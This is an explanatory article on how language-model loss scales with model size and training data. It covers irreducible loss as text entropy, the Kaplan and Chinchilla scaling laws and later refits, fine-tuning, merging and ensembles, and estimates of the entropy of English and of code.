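# How model size affects the loss, fine-tuning and merging of language models

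## What do loss, power law and irreducible loss mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and their count, N, is the model's size. Over the past decade, researchers have found that larger models predict text better than smaller ones, and that the improvement follows a fairly simple curve, steep at first and then flattening. They call such curves scaling laws. The level towards which the curve flattens has caused some confusion, because people use "floor" for two different quantities, only one of which depends on model size.

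### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". In their example, which has a vocabulary reduced to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77. A program generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating. Researchers score a model on existing text by looking up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

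The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens. Suppose the text continues "all the fish", and the model gives "fish" a probability of only 0.05. With natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute 0.82, 0.26 and 3.00, so the loss is about 1.36 nats per token. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Nearly three quarters of the total comes from "fish". A model that gave "fish" 0.10 and the other two tokens the same probabilities as before would have a loss of 1.13. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

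The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes long and short passages comparable. But if two models split text into tokens differently, their losses are averages over different units, and Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing per-token scores between them. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares several model families and avoids this problem by reporting loss per byte of text.

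Training gradually adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a large body of text. A low loss on that text proves little, because a network with enough parameters can partly memorise it. Researchers therefore hold some text back and measure the loss on that too. The difference between the two losses is the generalisation gap, and a large gap is the sign of overfitting, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains. A low loss on held-out text is evidence that the model has learned regularities that hold beyond its training examples. This inference assumes that the training and held-out texts are drawn independently from the same distribution, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes.

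Unseen text is hard to find for models trained on much of the web. Test passages can end up in the training data, and the model then scores better on them than it would on unseen text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced this risk by testing public models on web pages collected in August 2026. The training loss can also be used if training passes over the text only once. Every token is then new to the model when it is scored, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) relied on this when they fitted their well-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

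### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. Suppose that after some context "tea" follows half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "cocoa" a quarter of the time. The best possible model predicts exactly those proportions, and its average loss is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 1.04 nats. A model that gives "tea" 0.25, "coffee" 0.25 and "cocoa" 0.5 has an average loss of about 1.21 nats. The extra 0.17 comes from the wrong probabilities, and better training could remove it, but no model can get below 1.04.

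This split is exact and holds for any model. Write p(y) for the true probability of the next token y in a given context and q(y) for the model's. The expected loss in that context is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Since log q(y) equals log p(y) − log [p(y)/q(y)], the sum breaks into two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable it is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Averaging over all contexts gives

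loss = entropy of the text given its context + average divergence.

The entropy term is the irreducible loss, E. It does not contain q, so E cannot depend on the model. The divergence term is the reducible loss, which *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines as the total loss minus E. Majumdar (2026) concludes in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that adding parameters or training data shrinks the divergence but does not change the entropy.

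E depends on the text and on how much context the model gets. Majumdar contrasts creative writing, where much of what decides the next word lies outside the prompt, with formal mathematics, where the problem statement determines the answer. Even in mathematics, the entropy of the raw tokens is above zero, because the same solution can use different variable names or formatting. Adding a relevant document to the prompt can lower the entropy of what follows. This changes the prediction problem, and the new E is the same for every model given the document.

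Nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text, so nobody can compute its E from the definition. Researchers estimate it instead, usually as the constant towards which a fitted curve descends. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) use the terms "irreducible loss" and "reducible loss" in this sense in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, where they fitted curves to models of images, video and mathematics. They state that reading the fitted constant as the entropy of the data requires assuming that an infinitely large transformer (the standard type of network for language models), with unlimited data, could match the true distribution exactly. If that assumption failed, the curve would level off somewhere above the entropy. The identity above does not depend on this assumption.

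### A power law with a floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Scaling laws for loss add a constant:

L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here N is the number of parameters, A is a positive constant that sets the scale, and the exponent a determines how fast the reducible part of the loss shrinks as N grows. Without the constant E, the formula would give a loss approaching zero as N grows, which is impossible for text with any unpredictability.

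Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) used the same form for models of heart recordings in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*. They calculate that multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the reducible loss to about half its original value if the exponent is 0.3, and to about 79% if it is 0.1. The table below uses invented round numbers, with E = 2 and an exponent of about 0.3.

| Parameters | Loss | Loss as a share of the row above | Loss minus 2 | The same, as a share of the row above |
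|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 | – | 1.6 | – |
| 10 million | 2.8 | 78% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 100 million | 2.4 | 86% | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 billion | 2.2 | 92% | 0.2 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 2.1 | 95% | 0.1 | 50% |

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, equal ratios take up equal distances. The reducible loss halves at every step, so its points fall on a straight line, log(L − E) = log A − a log N, with slope −a. The full loss shrinks by a smaller percentage at each step, so its points follow a curve that flattens out. The points form a straight line only when the correct value of E is subtracted from the loss. Subtracting 1.9 instead of 2 gives successive ratios of 53%, 56%, 60% and 67%, so the points curve again. Such a slight curve is easy to miss over a narrow range of model sizes, which is one reason E is hard to estimate accurately from data.

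A large drop in reducible loss can look negligible in the full loss. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 3.12 nats per token and an exponent of 0.24. By their formula, going from 10 million to a billion parameters lowers the full loss from about 3.18 to 3.14, little more than 1%, but lowers the reducible loss by two thirds.

### Two different floors

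So far size has been the only thing that varies. The law of Hoffmann and colleagues also includes D, the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They derive the form by comparing three predictors. The first is the ideal predictor, whose loss is E. The second is the best possible transformer with N parameters, whose loss exceeds the ideal by A/N^α. The third is the transformer that training actually produces from a single pass over D tokens, whose loss exceeds the second's by B/D^β. They assume that this last gap depends only on D, not on N.

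If the model's size stays fixed and the training data grows without limit, the data term shrinks to zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. This is also a floor, because no amount of text will take a model of that size below it, but it is higher than E. In the table, which leaves out the data term, this floor is 2.8 for a model with 10 million parameters and 2.2 for one with a billion, while E is 2 for both.

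Increasing N lowers the size-dependent floor but does not change E, which is a property of the text and the same for every model. The claim that "larger models reduce irreducible loss" is therefore true only if "irreducible loss" means the size-dependent floor.

The size-dependent floor determines whether more data can make up for fewer parameters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss that a large model reaches with limited training to the loss that a smaller one would approach with infinite data. Suppose the billion-parameter model in the table has a loss of 2.3 after training on a limited amount of text. A model with 600 million parameters has a floor of about 2.23, so it could match the larger model with enough text. A model with 100 million parameters has a floor of 2.4, so it could not match the larger model with any amount of text. The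 break-even size in this invented example, where the floor equals 2.3, is about 260 million parameters. Huang and colleagues call their argument phenomenological because it assumes that the fitted power law holds in the limit of infinite data, which no experiment reaches. They note that the law may not hold there.

Papers use L∞ for different quantities. Henighan and colleagues write L∞ for the irreducible loss, while Huang and colleagues write L∞(N) for the loss that a model of size N approaches with infinite data. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) also write L∞(N), but for the loss approached as the number of models combined into one grows without limit. They call this loss the "size-dependent floor". As N grows, it approaches a constant they call the "irreducible floor". By the identity above, that constant cannot be lower than the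 entropy of the text, but it would be higher if the method of combining models still added some loss at enormous sizes.

### Base models, experts, merging and ensembles

All of this applies to a base model, which is a model that has only been through pretraining, its first, general round of training. Developers usually then change the base model.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a base model on new and usually narrower data, such as legal text or worked mathematics problems. An expert is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on one domain or task. Wang and colleagues made nine experts from each of their base models, including one each for algebra, biology and computer code.

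Merging combines the parameters of several experts into a single model without further training. The simplest method is to average each parameter across the experts. The merged model is the same size as each expert and takes no more compute to run.

An ensemble keeps its member models separate and averages their predictions, so every member has to run on every piece of text. Averaging helps to the extent that the members disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure this with the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. Averaging does not remove errors that all the members share, so those errors do not show up in the spread.

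Fine-tuned models, merged models and ensembles still assign probabilities to the next token, so their loss on a given text has the same lower limit, E, as the base model's. But fine-tuned models are often tested on different text, such as solutions to algebra problems instead of general web pages, and that text has its own E. A lower loss on the new text may therefore reflect easier text as well as a better model.

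## How does loss fall as a language model gets larger?

Researchers worked out the basic laws in three papers between 2020 and 2022. The papers agreed that loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but they disagreed on how developers should split a larger computing budget between a larger model and more training text.

### The first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a set of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For models with ample data, trained close to the point where they stop improving, they fitted

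L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the model size N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. When the amount of data was the limiting factor, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a similar law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The formula sets no minimum above zero, and they saw no flattening in the range they tested, but they noted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

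Kaplan and colleagues also studied how to spend a fixed amount of compute, meaning the arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. Larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens, and the researchers concluded that it was best to train a very large model and stop well before it converged. In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use less than twice as much text.

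Kaplan and colleagues derived this advice from a law for the number of training steps, which is separate from their law for dataset size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice seems to contradict the exponents, since the loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). But the 0.095 describes models that could pass over a limited dataset several times.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues added the constant floor to the law for images, video and mathematics, where most of the size exponents were between 0.13 and 0.24. For language they kept a law without a floor, with an exponent of 0.070, because they could not meaningfully estimate where the loss would level off, even from the largest language models. The best model size for a compute budget C again grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain.

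Leaving out the floor changes the exponent a lot. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without a floor for six models from Pythia, an open family trained on 300 billion tokens. The exponents differed by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without a floor had almost ten times the mean squared error. Leaving out the floor probably affects the 0.070 exponent for language in the same way.

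### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

- They found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. This gave C^0.49.
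- They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses, which gave C^0.46. The published coefficients were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The fitted formula leads to a best split as follows. If 6ND is fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The loss is lowest where the gain from the one exactly offsets the harm from the other, which happens when

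αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, this power is one half, so size and data should grow at the same rate and the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The first two methods, which do not use the formula, give about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The researchers were somewhat cautious about the Pile results, because Chinchilla's training set was more than four times as large and could contain more of the test text. A smaller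 model also takes less compute to run, which the calculation leaves out, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train an even smaller model for longer.

### Why the two recommendations differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it usually rises during a short warm-up and then decays. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Partway through it, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than in a run planned to end at that point. Shorter runs therefore looked worse than they needed to, which could distort the comparison between model size and the amount of training data.

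This turned out to be a small part of the story. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, the exponent for the best size started at 0.84 and changed as follows:

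- Counting the computation in the last layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out, which understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest.
- Shortening the warm-up for small models lowered it to 0.60. The original warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training by then.
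- Matching the decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and another optimiser setting for each model size gave 0.50, even with no decay at all.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla law was right and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found. Kaplan's N leaves out the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which is a large share of a small model's parameters. For models proportioned like Hoffmann's, going from 1 million to 10 million non-embedding parameters raises the total only from about 5.7 million to 20 million. The non-embedding count grows faster than the total, so the exponent fitted to it is larger. Their calculation gave 0.74 to 0.78 for Kaplan's range of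 sizes, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Pearce and Song calculate that parameter counting at small scale accounts for nearly the whole gap, while Porian and colleagues find in their experiments that it accounts for less than half. But Porian and colleagues started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, whereas Pearce and Song started from the published 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. Both papers support Hoffmann's recommendation and find that learning-rate decay mattered little. Embeddings and warm-up are minor details in a large model, but they distorted the results from the small models that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from.

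### The Epoch AI replication

The coefficients from Hoffmann's third method imply about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that the other methods gave and that Chinchilla used. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, explained the discrepancy. Without the original data, the researchers reconstructed 245 runs from a published figure. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01. They then refitted the law, leaving out five outliers with very little text per parameter.

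Rounding caused part of the problem. The paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounded exponent inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The other fault was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The resulting scale caused the optimiser to stop before it reached the best fit, as one of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors confirmed. The same fault explains the implausibly narrow confidence interval for the third method's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the interval by refitting the law to many resampled versions of the data, but the optimiser barely moved from its starting point each time. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required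 about 600,000 training runs.

Their refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit hardly changed the size exponent but raised the data exponent considerably. The standard error is about 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for the floor. For Gopher's compute budget, the original coefficients give a best size of 40 billion parameters. The refitted ones give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's size and training data. The corrected formula therefore agrees with the recommendation, though its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

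In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann's reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They refitted the law with three different sets of counts, and neither the coefficients nor the recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter changed meaningfully.

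### A worked example

The size term in the refitted law, 482.01/N^0.3478, is about 0.36 nats for a model with a billion parameters, 0.16 at 10 billion, 0.08 at 70 billion and 0.03 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the term by about 55%. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers it by 0.20 nats, while going from 70 billion to a trillion lowers it by only 0.05.

The table adds the data term in two ways, first with every model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher was, and then with 20 training tokens per parameter. The largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

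| Parameters | Size term | Data term, 300 billion tokens | Loss | Data term, 20 tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.31 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.13 | 2.11 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1.88 |

With 300 billion tokens, the data term makes up about a quarter of the reducible loss at a billion parameters and four fifths at a trillion. The data and model-size terms are equal at about 17 billion parameters. Above that size, most of the remaining reduction has to come from more text, and even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.95. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a slightly lower loss (1.97) than a trillion-parameter model trained on 300 billion (1.98), and uses about a third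 of the compute.

The example also helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 when later fits gave about 0.35. With unlimited data, the refitted law gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at 1 billion. A power law without a floor that passes through those two points has an exponent of 0.08, and the same calculation between 1 and 10 billion parameters gives 0.04. Kaplan's exponent describes how slowly the whole loss falls in percentage terms over a limited range, while Hoffmann's covers only the part above the floor, which falls much faster.

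### How the exponents vary

Later researchers have mostly kept the Chinchilla formula, but the constants they fit differ. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to two large grids of training runs, their own and one from an earlier project called Farseer. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 117 models trained on computer code.

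| Fit | Training text | Parameters | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | mixed, mostly web and books | 70 million–16 billion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | same runs, refitted | same | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer grid | general text | 100 million–6.4 billion | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | general text | 134 million–4.9 billion | 0.34 | 0.31 |
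| Luo and colleagues | code | 200 million–3.8 billion | 0.49 | 0.30 |

For code, the loss above the floor falls faster with model size than in any of the other fits. Because a term that shrinks quickly needs less of the compute budget, Luo and colleagues recommend smaller models with more text. Their exponents imply that the best size grows only as C^0.38. They tested the recommendation at one large budget, where a model with 150 tokens per parameter reached a loss of 0.254, against 0.257 with 20 tokens per parameter and 0.259 with 424. This is good evidence that 20 is too low for code at that budget, but it does not test how the best ratio changes with compute. In a smaller experiment on code from GitHub, Hoffmann and colleagues had instead found that the best size grew as C^0.53, much as for ordinary text.

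Exponents also vary between families of models tested on the same text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed one floor for all the public families and found size exponents of 0.19 for Pythia, 0.22 to 0.25 for the Qwen and DataDecide families, and 0.31 for Delphi. Their fits include only N, so the exponents partly reflect how much text each model saw. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so their data term does not shrink with size. In the worked example, the reducible loss between 1 and 10 billion parameters falls with an exponent of 0.22 if every model trains on 300 billion tokens, and 0.36 if each trains on 20 tokens per parameter. This difference of 0.14 is larger than the 0.12 between Pythia and Delphi, so the fitted exponents are weak evidence that one architecture scales better than another.

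Keeping the ratio constant makes the size and data terms hard to separate in a fit, because they shrink together if every model in a study gets, for example, 20 tokens per parameter. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) worked out how widely the ratios need to vary for A and B to be well determined. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed their test, most by a modest margin. Hoffmann's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. The fitted size exponent also depends on how parameters are counted. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 when Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every parameter count in Hoffmann's data up or down by a constant of up to about 40 million.

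The true exponent may hardly vary, since so many things can shift a fitted one. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models share fixed exponents and differ only in their coefficients. In their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to a network's width and depth. The parameter count grows roughly as depth times width squared, which implies a size exponent of one third for networks of constant proportions. That agrees well with the fits to Hoffmann's data, less well with the Farseer grid, and poorly with the exponent of 0.49 for code.

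The formula itself may also need changing. In the worked example, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters saves 0.20 nats however much text there is, because the two terms are simply added. Videau and colleagues found that extra parameters actually help more when there is more text. They proposed

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. On their two grids, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula was most useful where a model had unusually much or little text for its size, and on their own grid it cut the average error for runs well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. Its exponents are not comparable with those in the table. With unlimited text the size term shrinks as N^(−αk), so the α of 0.73 on their own grid amounts to only about 0.23. On Hoffmann's original data k was much closer to 1 and the new formula was about as accurate as the old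 one, so the worked example is probably not far off within the range of those experiments.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All these laws assume that a model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each one. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. (These sub-networks are also called experts, but they are parts of one model, not separately fine-tuned copies.) Such a model has two sizes: the total number of parameters, which must be stored, and the number used for each token, which determines most of the compute.

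Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them per token. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a size term of 0.03 nats for the total count and 0.09 for the active count. The law was fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token, so there is no reason to trust either figure here. If models of every size use the same share of their parameters per token, switching from the total to the active count multiplies every N by the same constant, which changes the coefficient A but not the exponent. If larger models use a smaller share, the exponent changes too.

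One solution is to add a second variable to the law. Hoffmann and colleagues describe work from 2022 that modelled loss as a function of model size and the number of experts, and found that adding experts helped less as models grew. They note that this work used a fixed number of training tokens, which may have understated the benefit. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) lists several candidate formulas of this kind. The simplest is L = E + B/(N^α X^β), where X is the number of experts. In this formula, doubling the number of experts shrinks the reducible loss by the same percentage at every model size, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding. Other candidates let the benefit of extra experts level off.

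## How low can the loss go?

The two fits to Hoffmann's training runs put the irreducible loss at 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token. Both fits are for the same text, so at least one of these numbers is not the text's entropy. Besides the text, the estimate depends on the formula, the set of runs and the fitting program. Researchers estimated the entropy of English long before language models existed.

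### Shannon's guessing game and Hilberg's hypothesis

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the predictability of English by asking a person to guess a text one letter at a time. If the first guess is usually right, the text carries little information. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took and showed how to turn the counts into upper and lower bounds on the entropy. He used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, so completely random text would have an entropy of 4.75 bits per letter. When the reader knew the previous 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

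More context cannot raise the entropy of the next letter, on average, because a predictor can always ignore the extra letters. It is less clear whether the entropy levels off as the context grows. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg looked at Shannon's data again and suggested that the information per character keeps falling as a power of the context length. In its general form, Hilberg's hypothesis gives the entropy of a passage of n characters as

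H(n) ≈ hn + cn^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the entropy rate, the information each new character would still carry after unlimited context. When the passage gets one character longer, H(n) grows by the information in that character, which is about h + cβ/n^(1−β). This falls towards h as n increases. Hilberg took h to be zero and β to be about a half, so a character would carry a tenth as much information after 10,000 characters of context as after 100.

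His evidence was thin, since Shannon's data stopped at 100 letters. But the general idea is plausible, because long texts repeat themselves. A reader halfway through a novel already knows the characters' names and the author's habits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the loss of language models can also fall approximately as a power law in context length. Even so, h can still be above zero, because a source can keep drawing on a large store of facts that the reader gradually learns and still add something unpredictable with every letter.

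A real model has a limited context, so its lowest possible loss is the entropy given that much context. If Hilberg's power law holds, this is higher than the entropy rate h, and for a model that sees 1,000 characters it would be above zero even if h were zero.

### Why floors in nats per token are hard to compare

E therefore depends on the length of the context as well as on the text. A value in nats per token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits the text into tokens, because longer tokens carry more information each. Dividing by the average number of bytes in a token removes most of this effect:

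nats per byte = nats per token ÷ bytes per token

bits per byte = nats per byte ÷ 0.693

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran several model families on the same 96 web documents. By their counts, Pythia's tokens averaged 4.70 bytes, Qwen's 4.79 and Delphi's 4.92. (In plain English text, a byte is nearly always one character.) A loss of 0.40 nats (0.58 bits) per byte would be 1.88 nats per token for Pythia and 1.97 for Delphi. That difference of 0.09 comes entirely from the tokenisers, but it is as large as many of the differences that scaling laws are meant to explain.

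Even after the conversion, losses on different texts are not comparable. Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.479 nats per byte on C4, a set of web pages collected in 2019, but 0.395 on pages from 2026. Four other large models, from the DeepSeek and GLM series, had losses about 15% lower on the newer pages. Luo and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to code and got a floor of 0.2193 nats per token, about an eighth of the floors fitted to Hoffmann's runs. Code is more predictable than prose, but the two studies also used different tokenisers, so the ratio does not measure how much more predictable code is.

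The loss floor can change with the context length and the corpus, even within one study. For small models that read text byte by byte, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte on educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of context. Their estimate for recent web pages, with up to 1,024 tokens of context, was 0.458. Both the text and the context changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

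### An estimate from web pages of August 2026

Overlap between test text and training data makes the loss floor hard to estimate. For example, an earlier fit put the floor for C4 at 0.4365 nats per byte, but two public models, DeepSeek-V3-Base and GLM-4.5-Base, have since reached losses of 0.430 and 0.417. Either the fitted floor was too high or these models had seen some of the passages in training, and we can't tell which from the losses alone.

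This is why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used recent text for their main estimate. They took pages from the August 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept those containing a date between June and August. They filtered the pages for long English prose and limited how many came from similar websites. These precautions make overlap with the training data less likely but do not rule it out, since a new page can contain quotes from an old one. Language models probably wrote some of the pages, which might make them easier for other models to predict, but the study did not test this.

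The researchers then fitted a single floor to 28 groups of similar-sized models from five series: Pythia, Qwen, Delphi and two versions of DataDecide. For each group they modelled the average loss as

L(N) = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

The last term is the part of the loss that comes from disagreement between the models in a group. It was estimated first, from the models' predictions, and then held fixed. Each series had its own A and α, but all shared E because they predicted the same text. The best fit had E = 0.317 nats per byte.

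To see how much E could vary, they fixed it at many other values and refitted A and α each time. They kept the values for which the squared error was at most about 26% above its minimum. These ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. A model's average loss on unseen text cannot be below the entropy, so the lowest loss anyone has measured is also an upper limit on E. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, which lowered the top of the range to 0.334. In bits per byte, the estimate is 0.46 and the range is 0.38 to 0.48.

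The upper limit is the most reliable part of this result because it requires no formula, only a large enough sample of text that the model has not seen. The lower limit depends on the power law holding for models far larger than any in the fit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the range as a sensitivity test, not a true 95% confidence interval.

There are two reasons to suspect that the entropy is lower than 0.317. First, the formula has no term for the amount of training data. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount, so as size increases, their loss would level off at the entropy plus the extra loss from limited data. Second, the models trained on older text. A page from August 2026 can mention people and events that could not be predicted from text from 2020, and a larger model trained on the same old text would have no information about them either. Both effects would tend to raise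 the fitted constant.

DeepSeek's 0.48 bits per byte is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter. The two results do not conflict, because Shannon's reader saw 100 letters and the model saw roughly 2,500 bytes on average. Hilberg's original version, with h = 0 and β = ½, would lower Shannon's bounds to about 0.12 and 0.26 bits at that length. The model's loss is well above both values, but this does not refute Hilberg, because the loss is only an upper limit on the entropy and a better predictor might still reach them.

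### Could the floor be zero?

Besides the Chinchilla law, Luo and colleagues fitted the Farseer law to their code models. It is a more flexible formula in which model size also changes how quickly the loss falls with data:

L(N, D) = exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188) + G(N)/D^g(N)

G and g both shrink as the model gets larger. The first term, the size-dependent floor, has no constant added to it, so it falls to zero as N grows. With both N and D unlimited, the whole formula gives a loss of 0.0000008, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the loss on code may have no theoretical lower limit.

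The table gives the size-dependent floor according to each fitted formula. The largest model in the fit had 3.8 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Floor with unlimited data, Chinchilla law | Floor with unlimited data, Farseer law |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 billion | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The formulas nearly agree for the smallest models and differ widely for the largest, even though both fit the measured losses well. The average error was 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the Chinchilla law. The Farseer law also better predicted three larger runs that were not part of the fit. For the best of these runs, it predicted a loss of 0.2535, and the measured loss was 0.2538. The Chinchilla law predicted 0.2623, and its predictions for all three runs were 1.7 to 3.5% too high.

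The Farseer law's better predictions are fair evidence that the Chinchilla law is missing something for code, and the Chinchilla law's floor of 0.2193 may well be too high. They are much weaker evidence for a floor of zero, because they could come from the way the Farseer law combines size and data. A formula can combine them that way and still have a positive floor, as the one by Videau and colleagues does.

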